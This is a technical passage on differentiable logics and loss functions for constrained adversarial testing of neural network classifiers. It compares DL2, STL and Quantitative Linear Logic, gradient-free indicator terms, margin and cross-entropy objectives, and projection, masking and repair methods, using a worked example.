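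Varnai and Dimarogonas give up associativity. Their "and" is a weighted average in which the lowest scores count most. With p_min for the lowest of the scores p_1 to p_M, and ν for a positive constant, it reads:

```
d_i = (p_i − p_min) / p_min

if p_min > 0:    sum of p_i · e^(−ν·d_i)            divided by   sum of e^(−ν·d_i)
if p_min < 0:    sum of p_min · e^(d_i) · e^(ν·d_i)   divided by   sum of e^(ν·d_i)
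if p_min = 0:    0
```

Brackets now affect the result. With ν = 1, combining the scores 1, 1 and 2 all at once gives 1.16, but combining 1 and 2 first, then the result with the other 1, gives 1.12. A program that parses an "and" of three or more terms as nested pairs therefore computes a different loss from one that parses it as a single list.

Shadow-lifting concerns only the points where all operands are equal. Elsewhere, raising one score can lower the combined score under this "and". With ν = 1, for example, the scores 0.3 and 0.8 combine to 0.379, while 0.3 and 0.9 combine to 0.372. In the running example, narrowing C's gap to A therefore slightly increases the loss for "not A". Log-sum-exp doesn't have this fault, because its derivatives are positive everywhere.

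The losses for "not A" at x0 can now be set side by side:

| Rules | Loss | Gradient | Property given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| DL2 | 0.24 | (2.2, −1.6, −1.6) | idempotence |
| Simonetto and colleagues | 0.30 | (2, −2, −2) | idempotence for "and", sensitivity for "or" |
| STL with ν = 1 | 0.38 | (2.74, −2.87, −2.87) | associativity |
| Quantitative Linear Logic with p = 5 | 0.28 | (2, −1.85, −1.85) | idempotence |

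All four gradients point in roughly the same direction, as expected with two alternatives of similar size. The losses differ more in how they respond to the scale of the logits. If all the logits were ten times larger, the minimum and the STL loss would grow tenfold, while DL2's product would grow a hundredfold with two rivals and a billionfold with nine. In Quantitative Linear Logic, larger logits have the same effect as a larger p, so the "or" would behave more like a plain minimum.

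Varnai and Dimarogonas prove a second limit: an "and" cannot be smooth everywhere and idempotent if its sign must also show whether the formula holds. If one score is 0 and the other positive, the combination has to be 0, since its sign must change there. Both derivatives at (0, 0) are then zero, so to first order a small equal rise in both scores has no effect, but idempotence requires the result to rise by the same amount as the scores. DL2 keeps the border between true and false exact, but its hinges have kinks. Quantitative Linear Logic at finite p is smooth but blurs that border, as the false hit at −0.039 showed.

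### What a proof assistant has checked

Proofs about these logics are short but easy to get wrong because they involve several sign conventions and special cases. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics* formalises seven of the logics in Rocq, a proof assistant (a program that checks every step of a proof). The seven are the Gödel, Łukasiewicz, Yager and product logics, DL2, the STL operations with finite ν, and their limit as ν goes to infinity. To compare them, the paper reverses DL2's signs, so that 0 is fully true and negative numbers are false.

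Its main algebraic theorem is that all of them except STL with finite ν form a residuated lattice. This is a structure that logicians use for many-valued logics. It has a minimum and a maximum, an associative "and" with a neutral element, and an implication that fits the "and": the combination of a and b is at most c exactly when b is at most "a implies c". In DL2 with reversed signs, this becomes a statement about ordinary numbers no greater than zero:

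```
a + b ≤ c      exactly when      b ≤ −max(a − c, 0)
```

The theorem covers an extended version of DL2, since Fischer and colleagues define neither this implication nor a separate minimum and maximum. The useful part for a tester is that reordering or rebracketing a long "and" in DL2 doesn't change the loss, although computer arithmetic may introduce small rounding differences.

The formalisation also proves which logics are sensitive to every operand. DL2 is, and the proof is easy because the derivative of a sum with respect to each operand is 1. Product logic and STL with finite ν are also sensitive, but the Gödel, Łukasiewicz and Yager logics and the STL limit are not. The proof for STL took the most work. Varnai and Dimarogonas had sketched it only for positive scores, leaving out the case in which some requirement fails, which is where a learning algorithm starts. The formalisation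 covers this case too, after adding L'Hôpital's rule for limits to the Rocq library. The derivative is one divided by the number of operands, as in the positive case. A separate proof shows, for positive scores, that the STL "and" approaches the minimum as ν grows. This limit is associative but not sensitive to every operand.

The work exposed errors in earlier pen-and-paper proofs, including some by members of the same team. They had assumed without proof that their fuzzy comparisons always produced values between 0 and 1, and they had to correct the definitions. The corrected values stay in that range but can still be wrong. As printed, the equality rule avoids a division by zero by assigning full truth whenever one side is the negative of the other, so it treats "1 = −1" as completely true. Logits often have opposite signs, so a tester who uses these comparisons for a label condition should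 first shift the logits to be positive.

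## Label conditions and other terms that give no gradient

DL2's rules produce a loss that is zero in the right places, but they don't guarantee a slope anywhere else. The loss that Nagisetty and colleagues print for an ordinary norm-ball attack with CGDTest shows the problem:

```
max(‖x − x0‖∞ − δ, 0)  +  η · [label of x = label of x0]
```

The first term is a hinge on the distance. The second is an indicator term, worth η = 0.5 while the two labels agree and nothing once they differ. (Their appendix sets δ to 0.02, but the main text gives a radius of 0.2 for the same attack, so anyone repeating the experiment has to choose between the two.)

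With δ = 0.1, the loss at x0 in the running example is 0.5. Every small step from x0 stays inside the ball and keeps label A, so the loss stays at 0.5. Its gradient at x0 is therefore (0, 0, 0), and gradient descent cannot move from there.

Descent also fails when it starts at (0.2, 0.5, 0.5), where the label is already B. The loss there is 0.2 because the first feature lies 0.2 outside the ball. Descent raises x1 to bring the input back into the ball. The loss falls to 0.05 as x1 approaches 0.35, then jumps to 0.55 because the label changes to A. The gradient doesn't reflect this jump, so descent continues to x1 = 0.4, where it stops with a loss of 0.5.

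A larger η wouldn't help either, because the gradient would still be zero. *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023) mentions that the corresponding constant in DL2, ξ, had little influence, as one would expect. The constant does matter under "or", where DL2 multiplies the losses of the alternatives. For "the label is not A, or x3 ≥ 0.6", the loss at x0 is 0.5 · max(0.6 − x3, 0). Its gradient pushes x3 up but doesn't push x1 down, even though lowering x1 could change the label.

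DL2's rule for "not equal" does much less harm when it compares logits than when it compares labels, because the indicator is 1 only at an exact tie for logits, but across the whole region where the network predicts A for labels.

### Where CGDTest gets its gradient

CGDTest's search moves because the algorithm adds a second loss, an ordinary classification loss for a target label that the user supplies. Each step follows the sum of the gradients of the constraint loss and the classification loss. If the label is B and the classification loss is cross-entropy, the classification gradient at x0 is (0.91, −1.32, −1.32), so descent lowers x1 and raises the other two features, which is the right direction for reaching B. The indicator affects only the stopping test, which requires a constraint loss of zero.

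This makes the search narrower than the formula, which allows any label except A, while the algorithm searches for only one. If the tester chooses C, the search fails because no input in the ball gets that label, even though inputs with label B violate the property. The notation is also easy to misread, because Nagisetty and colleagues use y for the label the algorithm should reach but also for the original label when they describe their flow attack. A program that passed the original label to the algorithm would push the search back towards A, and its stopping test would require the label to be both A and not A.

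A single target label also can't express the requirement that a disguised adversarial example keep its original label in second place. The original label usually ranks second just past the border between two classes, so the search may meet this requirement by accident. If a step goes too far and a third class overtakes the original label, no term in the loss corrects the ranking.

Writing the label condition in terms of logits, or replacing the indicator with a function that has a nonzero slope, lets the constraint loss itself provide the search direction.

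### Replacements for the indicator

Most replacements use the margin by which the original label y leads its nearest rival:

```
m(x) = z_y(x) − (largest z_i(x) over all i ≠ y)
```

At x0 this margin is 1.3 − 1.0 = 0.3. The label changes when m becomes negative. The main candidates have these values and gradients at x0:

| Term | Value | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator with η = 0.5 | 0.5 | (0, 0, 0) |
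| Hinge on the margin | 0.3 | (2, −2, −2) |
| Cross-entropy towards B | 1.08 | (0.91, −1.32, −1.32) |
| Ratio of logit differences | 0.375 | (1.56, −2.5, −2.5) |
| Sigmoid of the margin, temperature 0.1 | 0.95 | (0.90, −0.90, −0.90) |
| Indicator averaged over noise of size 0.05 | 0.98 | (0.59, −0.59) for x1 and x2 |

**Hinge on the margin.** If the label condition is written as comparisons between logits, the minimum rule for "or" gives the loss max(m, 0), where m = z_y − max_{j≠y} z_j. Its slope with respect to m is 1 wherever y still has the largest logit, so the slope does not shrink as the network becomes more confident in y. When the search aims for a chosen label t, the hinge applies to the largest other logit minus z_t.

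The hinge grows with the scale of the logits, unlike a distance term in the same sum. A weight that balances the two terms for one network can therefore be far too large or too small for another.

**Cross-entropy.** This is the usual loss for training classifiers. For a target t it is −log p_t, where p_t is the probability that the network gives to t. Its gradient is a weighted sum of differences between the gradients of logits:

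```
gradient of −log p_t  =  sum over i ≠ t of  p_i · (gradient of z_i − gradient of z_t)
```

The weights add up to 1 − p_t. At x0, A has weight 0.46 and C has 0.21, which gives the gradient in the table. *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues, 2020) divides a targeted attack into three stages on this basis. While the network gives at least 0.9 probability to some class r other than the target, the gradient is close to the full gradient of z_r − z_t. It weakens when no class reaches 0.9, and it approaches zero once the target has high probability. The paper's theorem gives zero for the whole last stage, which is an approximation because the weights still add up to 0.1 at p_t = 0.9.

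Losing the gradient after success does little harm if the search stops at the first violation, but it matters if the tester wants a confident wrong answer. Many versions of PGD use only the sign of the gradient, so a small gradient doesn't shrink their steps unless it is so small that the computer rounds it to zero.

If any wrong label will do, testers often minimise log p_y, the log-probability of the original label. The gradient is then weak at the start of the search, because the weights now add up to 1 − p_y, which is tiny when the network is confident in y. Multiplying all the logits in the example by 1,000 leaves the labels unchanged, but the probabilities of B and C at x0 become too small for single precision, so the computed gradient of log pA is exactly zero. Cross-entropy towards B still has a strong gradient there.

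Neither form of cross-entropy meets the definition of a constraint loss. At the violation (0.4, 0.6, 0.5), −log pB is still 0.88, so the program must check the label separately to determine when to stop.

**Ratio of logit differences.** Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, first replace the comparison of labels with a strict inequality between logits, then divide the margin by another difference to remove the scale. They adapt the ratio from an earlier loss by Croce and Hein:

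```
m(x) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)
```

The ratio is negative exactly when the label has changed, and it is at most 1. At x0 it is 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, and at (0.4, 0.6, 0.5) it is −0.1/0.7, about −0.14. Multiplying all the logits by 10 or 1,000 changes neither the ratio nor its gradient. A hinge on the ratio therefore gives a non-negative loss with a stable weight relative to the other terms.

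Dividing by the second difference creates a new flat direction. If B and C both trail A by 2, the ratio is 1, and if both trail by 0.1, it is still 1. A search that brings B and C equally closer to A therefore makes progress without reducing the loss. The table shows this effect mildly, as the slope is smaller for x1, which changes A's lead over both B and C, than for x2 and x3, which help only B. The ratio also needs at least three classes, so it can't be used for a network that only sorts tweets into offensive and inoffensive, or loan applications into accepted and refused.

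**Sigmoid of the margin.** A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Applied to the margin, it gives a smooth version of the indicator:

```
σ(m/T) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m/T))        slope with respect to m:   σ(m/T) · (1 − σ(m/T)) / T
```

The temperature T sets the width of the transition. A small T approximates the indicator closely, but the function is then also nearly flat away from the transition. At a margin of 0.3, the slope is about 0.45 for T = 0.1 but about 1e−11 for T = 0.01, which leaves the search practically as stuck as it was with the indicator. A large T also weakens the slope, to about 0.24 for T = 1. The temperature therefore has to suit the margins the search encounters, which differ between networks and between inputs.

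The sigmoid equals 0.5 at a tie and never reaches zero. A tester who wants a loss that is zero on violations could subtract 0.5 and apply a hinge, but the result is zero on the same inputs as a hinge on the margin, and its slope is less reliable. The sigmoid is a better choice when its upper bound is useful, for example to stop one very confident comparison from dominating a sum of many.

A tester can average the indicator over random noise added to the input x, instead of smoothing the formula. The averaged loss at x is the probability that x still has label A after the noise is added. Unlike the indicator, this probability changes gradually with x.

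Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation s = 0.05 in x1 and x2, while x3 stays fixed. At x0, about 1.7 per cent of noisy copies have label B. The share rises as x1 falls and x2 rises, so the averaged loss has the gradient (0.59, −0.59) in those two features. To estimate it, a program cannot average the gradients of the indicator at the noisy copies, because all of them are zero. It has to use the noise itself:

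```
gradient of the averaged loss  =  average of  [label of x + noise is A] · noise / s²
```

The estimate compares the directions that keep label A with those that change it. It uses only labels, so it works without access to the logits or the network's gradients.

This estimate needs many queries because the same gradient can be computed from only the copies with label B, with the sign reversed, and those copies are rare. With 100 noisy copies, fewer than two have label B on average, and the estimate for x1 has a standard error of about 0.5, almost as large as the value of 0.59. Ten thousand copies reduce the error to about 0.05. If the noise is reduced to s = 0.01, the nearest change of label is more than ten standard deviations away, so no realistic number of copies would reach it.

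### Experiments with different objectives

The best-known comparison of these losses is by Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. Their attack looks for the smallest change that gives an image a chosen label t. It minimises the distance from the original image plus c times an objective, where the constant c sets the weight of the label condition. They tried seven objectives on 1,000 instances from MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, and searched for the best c each time. With randomly chosen target labels and projected gradient descent, the results were:

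| Objective | Quantity that it uses | Mean ℓ2 change | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | Cross-entropy | 4.11 | 100% |
| f2 | Hinge on the difference of probabilities | 15.06 | 74% |
| f3 | Smooth hinge on the difference of probabilities | 15.84 | 74% |
| f4 | Shortfall of the target's probability from 0.5 | 7.60 | 71% |
| f5 | Logarithm of the target's probability | 3.47 | 100% |
| f6 | Hinge on the difference of logits | 3.41 | 100% |
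| f7 | Smooth hinge on the difference of logits | 3.43 | 100% |

The clearest comparison is between f2 and f6, which differ only in that f2 uses probabilities and f6 uses logits. With logits, the attack always succeeded and changed the input less than a quarter as much as with probabilities. Smoothing the hinge had almost no effect.

The mean change is calculated only over successful attacks, so an objective that fails on the hard cases can have a misleadingly low mean. When Carlini and Wagner counted only the hardest target for each image, the mean change was 4.10 for f4 and 5.89 for f6, but f4 succeeded on 35 per cent of images and f6 on all of them.

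They explain that along the path from an image to its adversarial version, the target's logit rises almost in a straight line, so its probability follows an S-curve that is nearly flat at first and steep near the decision boundary. They report an average gradient of 2^−20 near the original image and 2^−1 at the nearest adversarial example. The constant c must therefore be huge for the benefit of the first step to outweigh the added distance, but near the boundary the same c makes the distance term negligible. For f4, the average c was about a million. A sigmoid with a badly chosen temperature causes the same problem, since with two classes the probability of a label is the sigmoid, at T = 1, of its margin.

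This explanation doesn't fit cross-entropy, although Carlini and Wagner apply it to f1 as well. The logarithm divides the gradient of the probability by the probability, so the loss gradient stays large while the probability is tiny. The printed formulas for f1 and f5 also appear to be wrong. In f1 the cross-entropy has a minus sign, so minimising the objective would make the target less likely, and f5 takes the logarithm of 2p_t − 2, which is never positive. With the obvious corrections, f1 and f5 have the same gradient up to a constant factor, which the search for c should compensate for. Their different results therefore remain unexplained, and the experiment is weak evidence against cross-entropy.

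A second fault is that f4 and the corrected versions of f1 and f5 treat a probability of 0.5 as the threshold for success, but with three or more classes a label can win with less. At the violation (0.4, 0.6, 0.5), B wins with a probability of about 0.42. No permitted input gives B more than this, so f4 never reaches zero in the running example and a search that relied on it would report failure.

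Ozbulak and colleagues compared losses by attacking ResNet-50, a large image classifier. They generated 1,000 adversarial examples with each loss, all with chosen target labels. In one experiment they rescaled the steps so that every loss changed the image by the same total amount per step. Cross-entropy then took 55 steps on average to reach the target label, compared with 80 for the target's logit alone, 95 for the difference of logits, and 116 for the sign of the cross-entropy gradient. Cross-entropy also needed the smallest total ℓ2 change.

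When each gradient was instead multiplied by the same constant, the order changed. The sign version came first, with 80 steps against 114 for cross-entropy, because taking the sign makes each step larger. An attack may therefore look fast only because it takes larger steps.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because they used the gradient differently. Carlini and Wagner added the objective to a distance term with one fixed weight, so changes in the size of its gradient mattered a great deal. Ozbulak and colleagues rescaled each step so that only the gradient's direction mattered, and cross-entropy did well. A constraint loss that adds several terms is closer to Carlini and Wagner's setup, so a logit margin or ratio is safer. For PGD on a label condition alone, cross-entropy towards a chosen label is a good option.

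No single loss has since become standard. AutoAttack, a widely used set of attacks by Croce and Hein, runs versions with cross-entropy and with a ratio of logit differences. It had the best time score of 14 tools in Nagisetty and colleagues' tests on norm-ball properties, where Carlini and Wagner's attack came fourth. That ranking compares whole attacks, including their step sizes and restarts, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the losses. A tester with time for two runs gains more from using two different losses than from repeating one.

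### Ties and required margins

A plain hinge on the margin reaches zero when the two logits are equal, but a strict label condition still fails there. The running example can produce such a tie. If each step of the search lowers x1 and raises x2 by 0.025, the third step arrives at (0.425, 0.575, 0.5), where zA and zB are both 1.15. The hinge is zero, so a program that looks only at the loss reports a violation. Software that resolves ties in favour of the first class still returns label A. (Rounding may break the tie either way on a real computer, which makes the outcome even harder to predict.)

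Ties are more likely when the search also minimises distance. The closest input with a new label lies on the border between two classes, where their scores are equal, so a good minimiser will converge to that border. Carlini and Wagner state that their objectives are at most zero exactly when the input has the target label. For f6, this is true except at ties.

DL2's indicator for strict "less than" correctly keeps the loss above zero when the two sides are equal, but it provides no gradient. The hinge has a kink at the same point, and software may return a slope of zero there. If it does, the search stops just short of a violation.

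Requiring a margin κ solves both problems:

```
max(m(x) + κ, 0)
```

This loss is zero only when another label's score exceeds the original label's by at least κ, and its slope is still 1 when the two scores are tied. Carlini and Wagner use the equivalent form max(−κ, m) for a chosen target, so the minimum is −κ instead of zero. They set κ to 0 for their main attacks and recommend larger values for finding confident errors. A margin also allows for small changes after the search, such as rounding each pixel to one of the 256 levels an image file can store.

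Too large a κ hides real violations. With x3 fixed at 0.5, B beats A by 2·(x2 − x1) − 0.3, so the condition becomes:

```
x2 − x1 ≥ 0.15 + κ/2
```

For κ = 0.05, the difference must be at least 0.175. The ball allows up to 0.2, so solutions remain, but they fill only a quarter of the original triangle. For κ = 0.2, the difference must be at least 0.25, which is impossible, so the search ends at the corner (0.4, 0.6, 0.5) with a loss of 0.1. It does not report success, even though this input violates the property.

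A program avoids this error if it checks the original strict formula at every step and saves any input that satisfies it, whatever the loss. The margin then affects the search but not which inputs the program accepts. If κ only has to prevent ties, a value slightly above the rounding error of the logits is enough.

Useful values of κ also differ between networks, because κ is measured in logits. Ozbulak and colleagues used κ = 20 for ResNet-50, which makes the target about 500 million times as probable as the next class, but the largest possible margin in the running example is 0.1.

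### Counting changed features

Terms other than label conditions can also jump. A tester may want a violation that changes as few features as possible, such as an image with three altered pixels. The number of changed features, often called the ℓ0 distance, is a sum of indicators, one for each feature. Its gradient is zero wherever it exists. A feature that has moved by 0.001 counts as much as one that has moved by 0.1, so gradient descent on this term doesn't move either of them back.

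The number of changed pixels gives no gradient, so Carlini and Wagner reduce it by repeating an attack that uses the ℓ2 distance, which does have one. The first run may change every pixel. After each run, they find pixels whose changes have little effect on the network's output, restore their original values and forbid further changes to them. They stop when the attack can no longer find an adversarial example. The last successful set of pixels is small, but a different order of removal might have produced a smaller one.

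In the running example, the first run changes x1 and x2. If either is fixed, x2 − x1 can reach at most 0.1, which is less than the 0.15 needed for a violation. The procedure therefore keeps both features, and two is the true minimum number of changed features in this case.

### Maximising the property's own loss

Even when every comparison in a formula is smooth, the search can be left without a gradient if the tester maximises the loss of the property instead of minimising the loss of the violation formula. With hinges, the two approaches behave very differently, although they seem to describe the same search.

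In the running example, the property requires that neither B nor C beat A. Its loss, and the loss of its negation without the terms for ties, are:

```
property:    max(zB − zA, 0) + max(zC − zA, 0)        at x0:  0       gradient (0, 0, 0)
negation:    max(zA − zB, 0) · max(zA − zC, 0)        at x0:  0.24    gradient (2.2, −1.6, −1.6)
```

Maximising the property's loss gives the search no direction, because both hinges stay at zero after any small step from x0.

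A hinge loss gives a gradient on only one side of the boundary between satisfying and violating the property. The property's loss measures how badly an input violates the property, so maximizing it can make an existing violation worse. A tester who starts from a correctly classified input needs the negation's loss, which measures how far the input is from a violation. A search for the worst violation can minimize the negation's loss until it crosses the boundary, then maximize the property's loss.

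A signed loss measures how far an input is from violating a constraint, or by how much it violates it. *Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation* (2024) gives the example of a constraint that the distance between a network's outputs is at most δ, which STL translates as δ minus that distance. This number is positive when the distance is below δ and negative when it is above δ, so lowering it leads towards a violation or makes an existing one larger.

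Even with the signed version, software usually returns a zero gradient at x0 itself, because the two outputs are equal there and the distance between them is at its minimum of zero. The search should therefore start at a random point near x0, where the gradient is nonzero.

An experiment in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* shows how much this matters. One of the properties it tests requires the logit of the true class to stay above a fixed threshold for all inputs in an ℓ∞ ball. This property is a single comparison, so the rules for "and" and "or" are not used. Networks trained with DL2 were each attacked twice with AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. One attack maximised DL2's hinge and the other used the signed loss of Quantitative Linear Logic.

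On MNIST, the attack with DL2's hinge found no violation for any test image, while the attack with the signed loss found violations for 37 per cent of images on the same networks. On Fashion-MNIST, the figures were 0 and 61 per cent. Random sampling in the ball also found none, which is consistent with the hinge attack having no gradient to follow and amounting to a few random guesses.

These figures are evidence against maximising DL2's hinge, but not against using DL2's rules to minimise the loss of the negation. Here that loss would be the hinge on the logit minus the threshold, which has a slope of 1 wherever the property holds by a margin.

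A signed loss doesn't guarantee a good attack either. Another property in the experiment required the logit of a piece of clothing to be higher than the logits of all footwear, and the reverse for footwear. On networks trained with STL, the attack using STL's signed loss found violations for only 0.2 per cent of images, while the attack using Quantitative Linear Logic's loss found them for about 44 per cent. The paper notes that the gradient of STL's "and" can point in a quite different direction from the gradient of the true maximum, but its experiments don't isolate the cause.

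## Constraints better enforced directly than penalised

If a condition concerns only the input, a program can often enforce it exactly, without running the network, by restricting which inputs the search may visit. A label condition has to stay in the loss, because finding inputs that satisfy it is the hard part of the search. In the running example, four of the five terms in DL2's loss concern only the input, so only the label term needs to remain.

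Fischer and colleagues point out that when a loss adds a hinge on a distance to a hinge on a logit, the two can differ greatly in size, and a gradient method then tends to reduce mainly one of them. A penalty weight can correct the imbalance, but enforcing one of the constraints outside the loss avoids the need for a weight.

### Projection and the other indicator

Mathematicians also use the word "indicator" for a function that is zero inside a set S and infinite outside it:

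```
I_S(x) = 0  if x is in S,    ∞  otherwise
```

Minimising L(x) + I_S(x) means minimising L within S. This indicator gives a gradient method no more help than the one for labels, since its slope is zero inside S and doesn't exist outside. A program can still handle it exactly, in two moves. It first takes an ordinary gradient step on L, which leads to some point u. It then chooses the point z that minimises

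```
I_S(z) + ½·‖z − u‖²
```

Every z outside S has an infinite value, so the minimum lies in S, and the second term makes it the point of S nearest to u. This is the projection of u onto S, so the two moves together are one step of PGD. With a finite penalty, u could stay outside S. If the indicator were only 0.5 outside S, for example, any u more than 1 away from S would stay where it was, because half the squared distance to S would exceed the penalty.

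Enforcing a label condition the same way would require the nearest input with a different label, which is what the search is trying to find. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) approximates that input by replacing the border between two classes with a flat surface and projecting onto the part of the surface inside a box. If the surface misses the box, the method takes the corner of the box closest to the surface. In the running example, the border is already flat. With x3 fixed, x0 projects to (0.425, 0.575, 0.5), where A and B tie. If the radius shrinks to 0.06, the surface misses the box and the method returns the corner (0.44, 0.56, 0.5), which still has label A.

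### Norm balls and their intersections

For the three common norms, the projection is a short calculation on the shift d = x − x0. *Multiple Perturbation Attack* (2022) gives the formulas for ℓ2 and ℓ1. Applied to the shift (0.25, 0.2, 0.05) with radius 0.1, the three projections are:

```
ℓ∞:   clip each entry to between −0.1 and 0.1            (0.1, 0.1, 0.05)
ℓ2:   multiply the whole shift by 0.1/‖d‖                (0.077, 0.062, 0.015)
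ℓ1:   move each entry towards zero by the same amount,
      stopping at zero                                   (0.075, 0.025, 0)
```

In the ℓ1 case, the amount is whatever brings the total change down to the radius, here 0.175. Finding this amount requires sorting the entries by size.

An image must usually satisfy a norm bound and a pixel range at once. Under ℓ∞ both sets are boxes, so their intersection is also a box and clipping to it is exact. Under ℓ2, a program can clip to the pixel range first and then scale down the perturbation to meet the norm bound. The result satisfies both constraints because scaling down moves the image in a straight line towards x0, which is also a valid image. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) notes that this guarantees an allowed point but not necessarily the nearest one.

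Projecting onto the norm ball and then clipping to the pixel range can give a different result from projecting onto both constraints at once, and the difference matters most under ℓ1. For example, suppose two pixels have values 0.9 and 0.5 in the range [0, 1], the ℓ1 radius is 0.4, and a gradient step raises the pixels by 0.5 and 0.3. Projecting onto the ball reduces these changes to 0.3 and 0.1. Clipping then reduces the first change to 0.1, so the total change is only 0.2. The nearest point that satisfies both constraints has changes of 0.1 and 0.3, which total the full 0.4.

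*Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) proves that projecting in two stages never lands further from x0 than exact projection and often lands closer, so the attack cannot reach part of the allowed set. It also shows that exact projection takes essentially the same time as projecting onto the ball alone. On two image classifiers, exact projection improved almost every version of the attack tested.

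Enforcing a constraint strictly from the first step can slow a search, because the best points often lie on edges and corners of the allowed set that take many steps to find. Croce and Hein therefore offer a version that starts with three times the permitted radius, then uses twice the radius, and keeps to the permitted radius for the last 40 per cent of its steps. Each time the radius shrinks, it projects the current image onto the smaller ball.

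### Holding features fixed

Region equality has the simplest projection of all: put the fixed features back to their original values. The program can get the same result by never updating them, which it does by setting their entries in the gradient to zero. This is masking. At x0, the hinge on the margin has the gradient (2, −2, −2), and masking x3 changes it to (2, −2, 0). A step of 0.1 against the sign of each entry then gives:

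```
(0.5, 0.5, 0.5) − 0.1·(1, −1, 0)  =  (0.4, 0.6, 0.5)
```

The new point is in the ball, so projection leaves it unchanged. It is the violation worked out by hand earlier, so the search succeeds in one step. A larger step would end at the same point after clipping.

The search is much harder when the equality is in the loss. Plain gradient descent on DL2's full loss, with a learning rate of 0.05, takes x3 from 0.5 to 0.58, then to 0.53, 0.48 and 0.60. The label term pushes x3 up and the equality term pulls it back towards 0.5, but the pull has a fixed size, so it overshoots. After two steps, the input has label B and lies inside the ball, but the loss is still 0.03 because x3 hasn't returned to 0.5.

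Masking should come before any rescaling of the gradient. If a program first scales (2, −2, −2) to a length of 0.1 and then masks x3, the remaining step has a length of 0.082. With hundreds of fixed pixels, the step can become much shorter than intended.

PGD projects after every step and computes the next gradient at the projected point, as is explicit in Croce and Hein's definition. Nagisetty and colleagues are therefore wrong when they contrast their tool CGDTest with PGD by stating that PGD projects after gradient descent has finished.

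In the running example, resetting x3 to 0.5 after every step finds a violating input, while resetting it only at the end does not. With sign steps of 0.03 and no projection during the search, the search reaches (0.44, 0.56, 0.56) after two steps, where the label is B, and stops. Resetting x3 to 0.5 then returns the label to A. If x3 is reset after every step, the label is still A after two steps, so the search continues. The third step reaches (0.41, 0.59, 0.5), where the logits of A and B are 1.12 and 1.18, so the label is B.

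### Three ways to keep pixels in range

Carlini and Wagner compare three ways to keep every pixel between 0 and 1, each with its own fault.

The first is to clip the pixels after each step, as PGD does. They object to this for optimisers with momentum, which carry part of earlier steps into the next one. Clipping moves the pixel but leaves the stored momentum unchanged, so a pixel at 1 can stay there for several steps after the gradient has turned downwards, because the stored momentum still pushes it upwards.

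The second is to let the pixels take any value and clip them only inside the objective, so that the network always receives a valid image. If a pixel's stored value rises to 1.3, the network receives 1. Small changes to the stored value then don't affect the network's output, so the derivative is zero and the objective can't move the pixel back into range. The distance term in Carlini and Wagner's loss can still move it back, but a search without that term lacks this correction.

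The third is a change of variables. The search adjusts an unrestricted number w for each pixel and computes the pixel from it:

```
x = ½·(tanh(w) + 1)        slope of x with respect to w:   2·x·(1 − x)
```

Setting each pixel to x = (tanh(w) + 1)/2 keeps it between 0 and 1 for every w, so no clipping is necessary. However, plain gradient descent on w moves pixels less near the ends of this range. The slope dx/dw is 0.5 for a mid-grey pixel but about 0.02 for a pixel at 0.99. This slope scales both the gradient with respect to w and the resulting change in x, so its effect is squared. For the same gradient in x, the pixel at 0.99 moves about 600 times less than the mid-grey one. Adam, the optimiser that Carlini and Wagner mostly use, partly offsets this by adapting the step for each variable.

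A pixel at exactly 0 or 1 would need an infinite w. Images of handwritten digits have large areas of pure black, where every pixel is 0. Carlini and Wagner write in a footnote that they use a factor slightly above ½ to avoid dividing by zero. The pixels can then go slightly out of range, so the final image still needs clipping.

Carlini and Wagner's results don't support the objection to projection. With the hinge on logits and randomly chosen target labels, all three methods succeeded every time. Projection gave the smallest mean ℓ2 change (3.41, compared with 3.47 for the change of variables and 4.11 for clipping inside the objective), even though Adam uses momentum. With the hinge on probabilities, which already has a weak gradient, projection succeeded in 74 per cent of cases and the change of variables in 44 per cent. They nevertheless use the change of variables in their main ℓ2 attack.

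The same substitution can enforce an ℓ∞ ball. In the running example, x1 = 0.5 + 0.1·tanh(w1) keeps the first feature between 0.4 and 0.6. No finite w reaches the corner (0.4, 0.6, 0.5), but the search can still find (0.42, 0.58, 0.5), which also has label B.

### Repairing features that depend on others

If a step lowers the amount of the example loan from 10,000 to 9,000, the program can recalculate the monthly instalment and overwrite 332 with 299. This method, called repair, makes the loan equation hold to within rounding error, whereas a penalty only pulls the instalment towards the right value.

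*Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023) combines repair with the other methods in a version of PGD for tabular data. At each step, the attack masks the features that an attacker can't change, follows the gradient, projects onto the norm ball and the limits of each feature, and then repairs relations of the form "feature = expression". Other relations, such as "open accounts ≤ total accounts", stay in the loss as penalties.

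Because repair comes last, it can move a row out of the ball that the projection has just put it into. If the ball allows the instalment to change by 20, the repair above breaks the limit by changing it by 33. Simonetto and colleagues' published success test checks the label and the relations but not the distance, so a tester who copies the procedure should add a distance check.

Repair can also erase the search's progress. If the classifier approves loans with a low instalment, a gradient step lowers the instalment directly, but the repair puts it back because the amount, rate and term haven't changed. It is better to remove the instalment from the search variables and calculate it inside the loss. The gradient for the amount then includes its effect on the instalment, about 0.033 for each unit borrowed at 1 per cent a month over 36 months. The search can lower the instalment by lowering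 the amount, and every row it visits satisfies the equation. This works whenever the formula is differentiable and the other features are free to change.

Integer features need rounding. Simonetto and colleagues round against the direction of the change, which keeps a value from crossing its upper or lower limit. But if the program rounds after every step, a change of 0.9 becomes 0, and small steps never add up to a whole unit. A tester can avoid this by storing the unrounded value for the search and rounding a copy for the network.

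### Evidence from DL2's queries

DL2 also removes some constraints from the loss. During training, it removes those that describe convex sets with a fast projection, including line segments and ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ balls, and enforces them with projected gradient descent (PGD). (A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.) When answering queries, it removes only box constraints and passes them to L-BFGS-B, an optimiser that accepts a lower and an upper limit for each variable.

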